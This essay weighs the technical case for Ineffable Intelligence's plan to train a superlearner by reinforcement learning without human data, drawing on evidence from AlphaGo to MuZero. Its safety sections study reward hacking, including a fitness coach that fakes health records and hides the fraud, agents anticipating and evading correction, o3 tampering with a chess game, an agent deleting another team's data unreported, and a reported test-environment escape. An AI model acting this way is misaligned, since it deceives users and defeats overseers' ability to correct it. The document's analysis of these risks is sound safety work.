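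After a failure, someone also has to replace the part. A cloud provider can move an ordinary virtual machine to another computer while it runs, but according to Google's documentation this is impossible for machines with GPUs, so even planned maintenance interrupts the work. Operators usually keep spares. If each of the stops on 10,000 GPUs took a tray of four GPUs out of service for two days, an average of nine or ten trays would be out at any time, and a single spare rack of 18 trays would nearly always cover them.

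However, a spare in another rack is little help to a job that needs all its GPUs on the same NVLink network. The operator can instead hold back one tray in every rack, which sets aside 5.6% of the cluster but lets the job resume without waiting for a repair. Ineffable could use the held-back GPUs as actors until they are needed, since interrupting an actor does little harm.

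## Judging whether learning without human data can reach the goal

Even a reliable cluster is wasted if the training method cannot work. In April 2025, while still at DeepMind, Silver made the case for his method in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, written with Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on RL. The paper argues that an AI trained to imitate people can become competent at much of what people do, but probably cannot go far beyond them that way.

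### The argument from experience

Part of the argument for learning without human data is that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. Human data also doesn't contain proofs that nobody has found. An agent acting in an environment produces new data for as long as it runs, and the data can improve as the agent does.

Human judges may mark down a good plan that they do not understand. Silver and Sutton therefore want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after the action. For example, a teaching agent would earn reward from its pupil's exam results, and an agent designing materials would earn it from the material's measured strength. They also want agents to learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, and perhaps to reason in something more efficient than human language.

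They support this with a thought experiment. An AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People had to run experiments and correct their ideas to get past each of these ways of thinking. This is a good argument that human data is not enough, but it gives little support for doing without that data, because the physicists who overturned Newton had all studied his work first.

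The case for Ineffable's method combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- **RL is needed.** No system can get far beyond human knowledge by learning from human data alone.
- **Human data is unnecessary.** A system that starts from nothing can get there too.
- **Human data is harmful.** A system that starts from human data ends up worse than one that does not.

Silver and Sutton argue mainly that RL is needed. They expect agents to learn "predominantly" from experience, and suggest that a little human data could support a great deal of autonomous learning. They also note that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience, but that experience includes people. Ineffable's plan depends on the bolder claim that human data is unnecessary. According to Kahn, RL purists such as Silver go further and say that an AI must discard human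 knowledge to reach superintelligence.

To succeed commercially, Ineffable needs something close to the claim that human text harms learning to be true. Human text is cheap, and Ineffable's rivals already use it. If the text is merely unnecessary, a company that leaves it out will pay for many GPU-hours to rediscover what the text already contains.

### Go with and without human games

The best evidence comes from Go. In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only by self-play. Its neural network looks at a position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network, and the share of simulations that start with each move gives a second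 and usually better set of probabilities, q. At the end of the game the program also knows the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces

loss = (z − v)² − Σ qₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalises disagreement with the search, and the third keeps the parameters θ small. If the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search uses 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it, the network's new target for that move is 50%. A better network then makes the next search stronger, which produces better targets.

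After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After three days and 4.9 million games it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, running on 4 TPUs while AlphaGo Lee used 48. It rediscovered many standard human sequences of moves and eventually favored some new ones. It learned about "ladders", long chains of forced captures, only late in its training, though human beginners learn about them early.

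The researchers also trained a network of the same design only to predict the moves in human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network overtook it in playing strength within a day. This is strong evidence that RL is needed, at least in Go, because the network trained on human games had no RL. The comparison cannot show whether human games would have harmed a system that went on to learn by RL.

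The closest thing to a test of that is AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but learned first from human games. The figures below are Elo ratings, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | No | 5,185 |

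AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, so starting without human data did not leave it weaker in the end. But Huang and Lin of Sequoia credit the whole rise in rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000 to replacing human data with pure self-play, and the ratings in the table contradict this. Master, which used human data, had already gained 1,119 of the 1,446 points. The remaining 327 points are less than a quarter of the rise, and removing human games may not account for all of them, because Master also kept some handcrafted features and an older way of evaluating positions. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues found that two improvements to the network's design were worth about 600 points each.

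AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol also counts against the claim that learning from human data does harm. Commentators took the move for a mistake, but it later helped AlphaGo win the game. Kahn uses it to show why human judges might punish brilliance. However, AlphaGo had begun by learning to predict human experts' moves, and that training did not stop it from playing this one.

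In *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), Silver and Hassabis attributed the program's strength to its freedom from the limits of human knowledge. The computer scientist Satinder Singh similarly concluded, in a commentary quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), that AIs based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. The psychologist Gary Marcus disagreed in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), arguing that the tree search was human knowledge that the designers had built in. Silver and colleagues list what else they supplied, including perfect knowledge of the rules, the legal moves in every position, and the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected.

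### AlphaZero, MuZero and a learning rule found by machine

AlphaZero removed some of this help by not using board symmetry and by applying one algorithm to three games with almost no tuning for each. In the 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues report 100-game matches against the best programs of the time.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
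| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day run | 60 | 0 | 40 |

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. Stockfish's developers objected to the match conditions: a fixed minute per move and only one gigabyte of memory for storing analysed positions. The 2018 journal version reported a thousand games on fairer terms, of which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. Stockfish and the shogi program Elmo relied on evaluation rules that people had written and tuned, so these matches are evidence against handcrafted knowledge. They provide little evidence about human data, because no chess program that started from human games and continued with the same RL took part.

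*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which planned ahead without being given the rules. It learned a model of the game that predicted only the things it needed for planning, which were the next reward, the likely winner or score, and the best move. It matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in the board games and set a new record on 57 Atari video games. This is the most important result for Ineffable, because nobody can give a superlearner the rules of the real world. However, MuZero still needed to practise on the real game. It used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play, compared with about two hours of practice for the human testers whose scores serve as the benchmark.

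Another line of work has machines design the learning rule. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), published in Nature, Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues used a second neural network in place of the formula a researcher would normally write. This "meta-network" takes an agent's rollouts as input and outputs targets for the agent's policy and predictions. A population of agents learns from these targets in many games, and an outer loop adjusts the meta-network so the agents earn more reward.

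The rule found on the 57 Atari games averaged almost 14 times the human reference score, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, and outperformed every published rule. It also outperformed MuZero on 16 games that were not used in the search. A version discovered on 103 environments generalised even better. The abstract of Silver's 2025 Cambridge talk, *The Era of Experience*, describes such algorithms as better than any designed by humans, which is true on these benchmarks. The result matters to Ineffable because a good learning rule is probably what a system without human data needs most, and because Oh now leads the company's RL work. However, all the environments were games or simulated worlds with a score.

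### AlphaStar and AlphaProof began with human data

Two of Silver's best-known later systems started with human data. Vinyals and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) that AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 games played by people. Imitation alone made it better than about 84% of human players, and RL then took it above 99.8%. Human data also guided the RL, which penalised AlphaStar for straying far from its imitation of people and rewarded it for putting up buildings in the same order as human players. AlphaStar was much weaker when the researchers left the human data out.

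Using human data made sense for StarCraft. A player has to gather resources, construct the right buildings and train an army over thousands of actions before finding out whether the strategy works. A program that acts at random will hardly ever try a sensible strategy, let alone carry it out well enough to learn that it is good.

AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Silver and Sutton give it as an example of the transition to learning from experience, because it started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more. The human contribution was larger than these figures suggest. Hubert and colleagues (2025) report in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that the network had first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. Its practice problems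 also came from people, since a language model produced some 80 million formal problems by translating about a million human-written ones.

AlphaStar and AlphaProof are therefore evidence that RL adds a great deal to human data, but not that a system can do without it. The best evidence that one can is OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, which beat the world champions in 2019 without learning from human games. It needed the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play, and its designers gave it many small rewards for things that usually lead to victory.

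### What a game gives the learner

Go, chess and Atari have exact rules, so a computer can work out what follows from any move. Simulating a game takes so little compute that AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess. A game also ends with a clear result, so nobody has to decide what counts as success.

Little of this holds outside games. A thousand laboratories each running one experiment a day would need more than 13 years to run 4.9 million experiments, the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that even drugs designed with AI need trials that nobody can finish overnight. A clear result is also hard to define in science. An agent can measure the strength of an alloy, but there is no agreed score for the importance of a theory, which may take decades to judge.

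Yann LeCun, who thinks that language models are a dead end too, has long made a different objection to RL. In a 2016 lecture he compared learning to a cake, with RL as the cherry on top, because a reward contains so little information. The mathematics is simple. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

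The result of an attempt carries one bit of information on average when success and failure are equally likely. If one attempt in a million succeeds, the average is about 0.00002 bits, so the system needs some 47,000 attempts to gain one bit. By this measure, the results of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games contained at most about 600 kilobytes of information. The program learned much more from each game because its search also gave it a target for every move, but the search required the exact rules of Go.

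The objection is weaker against an agent that also learns to predict what it will see next. It can then use every image or measurement to correct its predictions, whether or not it earns a reward, and without human data. Silver and Sutton propose such a "world model", and MuZero's learned model is a limited version.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" acknowledges that agents like AlphaZero never moved from simulations with one precise reward to a world with many vague ones. As reasons to expect this to change, it cites agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that operate ordinary computers, and the reasoning of AlphaProof and of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All of these systems started with pretraining on human data, a step Ineffable plans to skip.

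### The odds of stumbling on a reward

A hypothetical chemistry robot shows how long an untrained policy might wait for its first reward. The robot has to take 30 steps in the right order to make a compound, with ten possible actions at each step and a reward only at the end. If it picks the right action with probability p each time, it succeeds with probability p³⁰. The table assumes a cluster that simulates a billion attempts a second.

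| Chance of the right action at each step | Chance of success per attempt | Average wait for the first reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (random) | 1 in 10³⁰ | 32 trillion years |
| 20% | 1 in 9 × 10²⁰ | 30,000 years |
| 50% | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 second |
| 90% | 1 in 24 | Less than a millionth of a second |

A modest amount of knowledge provides most of the benefit. A policy that has been trained on a chemistry textbook and is right half the time gets its first reward within seconds and can then improve through RL. A bigger cluster can't replace that knowledge, since even with a thousand times as many GPUs, the random policy would still take 32 billion years to get its first reward.

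The example exaggerates the difficulty in one respect, because real tasks usually have many solutions. If a trillion sequences of actions worked, the random policy would need about 32 years. Designers can also reward progress. If the robot received a reward after each correct step and could return to the last point it reached, it would need only about ten tries per step, or 300 in all. But then someone has to know which steps count as progress. In chemistry, that is human knowledge, even if the system receives it as a reward instead of text.

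Strong systems have failed on this problem. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, cross a rope and jump over a skull to reach a key before scoring any points. MuZero scored zero, compared with a human reference score of about 4,750.

One remedy is curiosity, an extra reward that the system gives itself for reaching new situations. DeepMind's Agent57 used curiosity to beat the human reference score on all 57 Atari games in 2020, including Montezuma's Revenge, without human demonstrations. Curiosity is the best reply that supporters of learning from scratch have to the table above, because a curious agent does not explore at random. But the real world, unlike a game with a limited number of rooms, has endless new things to look at. Nearly all of them are useless for any given purpose, so an agent rewarded for novelty can keep exploring forever without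 making progress.

### Worlds that might teach language or science

Ineffable has not described the environments it plans to use. *Ineffable Intelligence*, a page by Lightspeed, one of Ineffable's lead investors, mentions "engineering environments", which suggests software or simulated machines. The company's ambition to rediscover language and science raises separate problems.

To produce language, designers could put many agents in one world and give them tasks they can only solve together. Agents in such experiments develop signals, but Kottur and colleagues found in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017) that the agents' codes solved the task without resembling human language. The codes became more like human language only when the researchers restricted the agents' vocabulary and memory. A superlearner trained among other agents might develop a rich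 language that nobody outside the group could read. To learn English, it would need English speakers or English text in its world, and both are sources of human data.

An agent in a physics simulator can learn only the laws that programmers put into the simulator. If the simulator runs on Newton's laws, the agent will find Newton's laws, however intelligent it is. Huang and Lin imagine a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles, but it would need real measurements to discover something that physicists do not know. Simulators are more promising in much of chemistry and in other fields where people know the basic equations but cannot work out their consequences. An agent there could find a useful molecule that nobody had thought of, and a laboratory could then make and test it.

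Learned simulators might reduce the computation that simulated environments need. In a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun describes training a neural network to predict what happens inside a small cube of a detailed simulation, then applying it to a much larger space without computing every detail. Researchers could also run such a model in reverse to look for a chemical compound with the properties they want (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). But the network has to learn from a simulation or measurements that already exist, so it can speed up an environment more easily than it can replace one.

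Mathematics is the most favourable case, because a proof checker has exact rules, takes little compute and shows clearly whether a proof is valid. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Poesia and colleagues gave an agent only the axioms of a field, such as arithmetic. It learned by inventing conjectures that were hard for it but provable, and then proving them. It improved steadily at both tasks, and at proving some theorems from human textbooks. This demonstrates learning without human data outside a game, but the theorems were elementary. A checker also doesn't show which theorems are worth proving. For that, AlphaProof relied on human-written problems.

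Supporters can point to evolution as proof that intelligence can arise without a teacher. EQT Ventures, another investor, notes in *On a mission to make first contact with superintelligence* that agents acting in the world, with survival as their only feedback, eventually produced minds that discover mathematics. This proves that human data is unnecessary in principle, but evolution took a vast amount of computation. In a 2020 report on forecasting AI, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ operations. At Nvidia's figure for 8-bit training, ten thousand Rubin GPUs would take around 18 trillion years to perform that many, not counting the computation needed to simulate the Earth. Ineffable's algorithms would have to be enormously more efficient than natural selection. That is quite possible, since evolution was not optimized for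 efficiency, but the existence of human minds does not show how to do it.

### What language models discovered in autumn 2026

Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that reinforcement learning centred on human data had imposed a ceiling on its agents, which "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Within 20 months, this was no longer true in mathematics and computer science.

In October 2026 AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Fortnow (2026) discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false so that they meet a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis said that any algorithm needs at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI's AI found a faster algorithm and supplied a proof that a computer has checked in Lean. Anthropic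 published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean community certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People played a larger part here. Alpöge guided the approach, though he says Claude was far ahead of him by the end (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

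These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that human data is harmful. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is the clearest case. Researchers had assumed the hypothesis in many papers, and language models learn from such papers. If pretraining locked a system into human assumptions, the system should have kept this one. Perhaps a system without human data would have refuted it sooner, but no such system has produced a comparable result.

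It is unclear whether the results show that RL is needed, because the companies have disclosed little about how they trained the models. OpenAI has said since 2024 that it trains its reasoning models with large-scale RL, and Anthropic also uses RL after pretraining, but neither has published how much RL went into the models behind these proofs or how they perform without it. A proof checker is an ideal source of reward, so RL very probably contributed a lot. If it did, Silver was right that AI needs to learn from experience, but wrong that it has to start without human data.

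Earlier experiments with published details give mixed evidence. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that RL alone, applied to a pretrained model without any worked examples, raised its score on a difficult mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%. Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On this measure, models without RL did as well as those with it, or better. RL seemed to make the models find answers more reliably without expanding the range of problems they could solve. Those were small models with short RL training by the standards of 2026, so the finding may not apply to the models that made the discoveries. Still, it suggests that pretraining can supply the first success that a random policy would take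 trillions of years to reach.

As Silver's supporters can fairly point out, mathematics and algorithms are the fields most like Go. A computer can check a proof, so a language model can learn from experience there entirely inside a data center, and these results don't show that it could do the same in biology. But the same limits apply to a superlearner. In fields with quick, exact feedback, it will compete with systems that can use the same feedback and have also been trained on the literature. It will need more feedback than those systems when feedback is slow and vague, because it has to learn from experience what they learn from the literature.

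The results weaken the main reason for trying to learn without human data. In April 2025 an investor could believe that language models would never make a major discovery, so someone had to find another way. Ineffable now has to show that its approach can lead to discoveries that pretrained models with RL cannot make, or to the same discoveries more cheaply. The results do not refute the claim that human data is unnecessary, since one system's success with human data cannot show that another would fail without it.

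## Making a system that learns from its own experience safe

If the method works, Ineffable will have a very capable system whose aims come from its reward. Nobody can write everything people want into a reward, so designers reward something measurable that usually accompanies it, and the system learns to increase that measurement any way it can. In 2016, OpenAI rewarded an RL agent for points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

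Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Language models do it too, but pretraining has at least given them detailed knowledge of what people usually mean by a request and what people consider cheating. A superlearner would start without that knowledge, and without any human values, unless its designers found a way to build them into the environment or the reward.

### A fitness coach that maximises its score

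Silver and Sutton imagine a user who asks an assistant to improve their fitness, and a reward calculated from the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. In a simpler version with invented numbers, the daily reward might be

R = s/1,000 + h

where s is the number of steps and h the hours of sleep recorded in the user's health app. The assistant can send the user messages and can also write to the app.

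| What the assistant does | Steps recorded | Sleep recorded | Reward | Reward with caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches patiently | 9,000 | 8 h | 17 | 17 |
| Pushes the user to exhaustion | 20,000 | 5 h | 25 | 15 |
| Writes false entries | 100,000 | 24 h | 124 | 18 |

The patient coaching the user wanted earns the least reward. Once the assistant has tried false entries, RL will strongly reinforce them. If the assistant normally earns a reward of 17, the bracketed term in the policy-gradient rule given earlier is +8 for a day of exhausting exercise and +107 for a day of false entries.

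A designer who noticed could stop counting steps beyond 10,000 and sleep beyond eight hours. The last column shows that these caps prevent the overexertion. They also remove most of the gain from fraud, but fraud still earns the maximum every day, whatever the user does. The designer might then stop the assistant from writing to the app. Even then, Steven Byrnes, who works full time on how to give RL agents safe motives, suggests in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the AI could take the tracker away and attach it to a paint shaker.

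### Silver and Sutton's proposal

Silver and Sutton accept that maximising one fixed signal does not look like a way to get an AI that people can steer. They propose that a neural network compute the reward from what the agent observes of the user and the world. In the simplest case this would be a weighted sum,

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

in which each s is a signal from the world, such as steps or exam results, and the weights w depend on the user's goal. The agent learns to maximise r, while a second process adjusts the weights so that users become more satisfied with the results. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. They apply it to a well-known thought experiment about an AI that turns all the Earth's resources into paperclips because someone told it to make them. With their design, they argue, signs of human concern would change the reward long before that.

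Feedback does help the fitness coach. To keep the sums simple, suppose that it enters the reward directly, as 5 extra points on a day when the user is satisfied and a loss of 10 when the user catches a false entry. Patient coaching then earns 22. If the user catches fraud with probability q, fraud with the caps in place earns on average

18 + 5(1 − q) − 10q = 23 − 15q

This is more than 22 only if q is below 1/15, or about 7%, so the assistant does better by being honest even if the user checks only now and then. But the assistant can also do better by hiding what it does. If it covers its tracks well enough to bring q down to 2%, it gets 22.7 from fraud and has no reason to go back to coaching.

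Silver and Sutton see two further safety benefits in learning from experience. One is that an agent that keeps learning can adapt, for instance by working around broken hardware or by noticing that its behaviour distresses people. But an operator's off switch also stops hardware from working, so an agent could learn to work around that too.

The other is speed. Experiments in the physical world take time, which may limit how quickly an AI can improve itself. That limit would not apply to most of what Ineffable seems to be planning. Fast AI Jobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes* shows that the company has advertised for engineers to work on simulated worlds, and a simulation runs as fast as the cluster allows. The limit would apply only when the system had to test its ideas in a real laboratory.

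The two acknowledge that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to intervene, that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret, and that their scheme offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment". On the DeepMind podcast in April 2025, Silver said he did not want to claim to have the answers and that the problem still needed an enormous amount of research.

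### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will come from RL agents more like MuZero than like a language model, but he thinks that their safety plan would fail and that nobody else has a better one.

Byrnes's central objection is that user feedback is one more measurement that an agent can manipulate. If the reward depends on people pressing a button marked "good", or on signs of happiness and distress, a capable agent can get more reward by pressuring, deceiving or altering the people. Adjusting the weights on these signals does not help if every available combination is dangerous to maximise. He compares choosing among a hundred such signals to choosing where to stand in a "100-dimensional snake pit", where a clever method of choosing is of little use.

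Byrnes then explains why RL researchers have had so much success without solving this. They train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, change the reward and try again. He expects this to keep working for quite a while. It stops working when an agent plans well enough to anticipate its programmers' intervention and work around it, the way a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. Such an agent would behave well while people could still correct it. The programmers would see steadily better demonstrations up to that point and might get no useful warning.

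Even a correct reward would not guarantee that the agent is safe. An agent that plans ahead evaluates its plans using its learned estimate of future reward, the V of the earlier formulas, and V can be wrong about situations unlike any in training. Researchers call the result goal misgeneralisation. Normally the actual reward corrects V afterwards, but if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward, the correction comes too late.

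The point about feedback follows almost directly from how RL works, and the fitness example shows it with three lines of arithmetic. Byrnes is less convincing when he writes that one can be "all-but-certain" that a seemingly kind agent of this type is only pretending. He finds a loophole in each reward that Silver and Sutton mention, but this does not prove that every possible reward has one. He says himself that a solution probably exists, since human brains also learn from reward and many people are kind. But the burden of proof is on whoever builds the system, and Silver and Sutton's sketch is too vague to meet it. Byrnes asks them to write out the reward as code so that others can look for faults.

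Sutton answered Byrnes on X within days, and Byrnes replied there. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton had suggested that people fear AIs that "don't even exist yet" because they see them as outsiders. Byrnes responds that Silver and Sutton themselves predict the abilities of future AIs from their algorithms in their paper, and that one can predict the AIs' motives in the same way.

Part of the disagreement is about whether an agent's reward should depend on human judgment. Silver wants to remove human judgment from the reward, because he considers it a ceiling on performance. Other researchers at DeepMind consider it a safety feature. Their method, MONA, rewards an agent only for the immediate results of each step and for a supervisor's approval of that step, so the agent has no incentive to carry out long schemes that the supervisor cannot follow. Byrnes thinks that both sides are right,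 and that MONA is too restrictive to produce the most powerful AI.

### Whether leaving out human data could help

A system trained without human data would arguably be safer. Computer Weekly notes that it would avoid the flaws and biases of systems built to imitate people. Human text contains plenty of lies, threats and fraud, as well as stories in which an AI turns on its makers and instructions for breaking into computers. A system trained only in a simulated world would know nothing about the internet, bank accounts or human weaknesses, so it would struggle to exploit them.

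The argument that a superlearner is safe because of what it doesn't know holds only until it learns those things. One that stayed inside a simulator and produced only, say, alloy designs could be fairly safe. But Ineffable wants one that rediscovers language and science and then goes beyond them, and a system that can discover quantum mechanics can discover how its own computer works. It would also have to learn about people to be of much use to them.

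The argument about copying deception is weaker, because an agent can learn deception without seeing it. Poker programs trained by self-play bluff extremely well without having watched a human player, because bluffing wins money. The fitness example also rewards concealment, so leaving out human text removes examples of deception but not the incentive to deceive.

It also removes a useful source of decent behavior. Byrnes argues that language models are mostly decent because pretraining turns what they read directly into how they behave, and most people behave decently most of the time. An RL agent that watches someone wait patiently in a queue learns only that queuing gets ice cream. It has no reason to queue if pushing in works better. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes adds that designers write RL rewards in code, whereas a developer can tell a language model not to cheat and expect it to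 understand the word. Rust (2026), in *The Shape of the Ask*, makes a related objection from psychology, largely through a poem by an AI persona. The objection is that children learn what matters in the world by seeing what matters to other people.

Ineffable could avoid part of this problem by using a language model to compute the reward. The superlearner would still learn from scratch, and the reward would reflect what people mean by "fitness". But the reward would then depend on human data, and the superlearner could earn more of it by exploiting the language model's blind spots.

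People would also have less to inspect. Engineers can read much of a language model's reasoning because it is in English. Huang and Lin of Sequoia list "non-human strategies for reasoning" among the attractions of Ineffable's approach, but Silver and Sutton warn that such strategies may be hard to interpret.

### How often today's agents cheat

No superlearner exists to test, so the current evidence comes from language models trained with reinforcement learning. The security company Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes its test, which used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

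The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
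| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates among Google's models alone range from 8% to nearly 63%, which suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains each model. Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar view in July. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all the institute's capability tests. According to CyberScoop, the researchers found no link between cheating and capability and suspect that training methods are the cause. When a user challenged them, fewer than half of the models said that breaking the rules was wrong.

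These figures partly support a prediction by Byrnes. When a reader of his 2025 post pointed to the dishonesty of OpenAI's model o3, Byrnes replied that it was a minor fault that the big companies would soon correct with existing methods. Judging by Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI has nearly corrected it in its newest models, but several competitors have not. By Byrnes's own argument, even a rate of 0.8% is only mildly reassuring, because a model that recognised the tests and behaved well only during them would also score low.

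*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts an experiment in which the research group Palisade told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, which they could not beat fairly. One of the models, o3, tampered with the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. Silver's AlphaZero learned to beat Stockfish without tampering, because legal moves were the only actions it had. A superlearner in a rich world would have far more room to cheat.

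Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round without an example to copy. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated.

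Something similar could happen among Ineffable's actors even if they never read one another's work. They all run copies of one policy, so when one actor finds a cheat that earns reward, the learners build it into the next version and send that version to every actor in the cluster. If the designers catch the cheat before it earns any reward, it doesn't spread, which is an advantage over Vaid's agents.

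InternetUA also reports that in July OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. It adds that Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat in training went on to worse misconduct. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, has long warned that people could lose control of AI systems that pursue what developers can measure instead of what people want. Gray Swan and AISI are measuring small cases of this mismatch.

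All these agents are language models, so they are limited evidence of how a superlearner would behave. They know about files, tests and graders from human text, and some of their cheating may depend on that knowledge. Cheating might also lead to worse behaviour partly because of human text, if a model has learned from it that cheats tend to be dishonest in other ways. A superlearner could lack that association, but it would also lack the decent habits that restrain language models. Older RL systems are closer to what Ineffable plans, and they also exploited loopholes, so reward hacking evidently does not require human data. One example is the CoastRunners boat. Another is a hide-and-seek experiment that OpenAI published in 2019, in which agents trained by self-play learned to ride on top of a box to get over walls, which their designers had not foreseen.

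### What Ineffable and its backers have said

Ineffable has said little publicly about safety. Silver has endorsed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Byrnes welcomes this but complains that Silver has not put as much effort into the problem as he put into AlphaGo. According to Rust's summary of a Wired interview on 27 April 2026, the day of the seed round, Silver again argued for systems that learn by trial and error and from simulated experience.

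Simulation could be a useful safety measure. Engineers can watch an agent in a simulated world for the equivalent of years, give it chances to cheat or do harm, and delete it if it takes them, all without endangering real people. But they cannot be sure that it will behave the same way in the real world, where V may be wrong and people could be hurt. The July escape also shows that an agent can get out of a test environment if the environment's security is flawed.

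Lightspeed, one of the lead investors, says somewhat more about safety than the company does. The passage on building the system safely in its *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) relies on Silver's character and his careful thought about the consequences of such systems. It includes no test, limit or outside check.

Lightspeed, Sequoia and the British government did not mention a safety framework when they announced their investments in Ineffable. Large laboratories use such frameworks to set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find one. The investors also did not say in their announcements who at Ineffable could stop a training run, or on what evidence.

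The UK government announced no safety conditions when it invested. Sovereign AI lists what it offers the company but no requirements in return. The investment terms are confidential, so they may include undisclosed conditions. The government already employs specialists at AISI who test other companies' models for this kind of behaviour, and it could require Ineffable to give them access in exchange for time on public supercomputers. Neither announcement mentions such an arrangement.

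Computer Weekly calls safety guardrails "a big hurdle" for a system of this kind, but its account of the Google Cloud deal mentions no safety terms. Cloud customers ordinarily accept general rules against illegal or harmful use, and neither company has said whether this contract adds to them. Google could switch the machines off in an emergency, but it would have trouble knowing when to, because the provider of a bare-metal machine sees little of what a training run produces.
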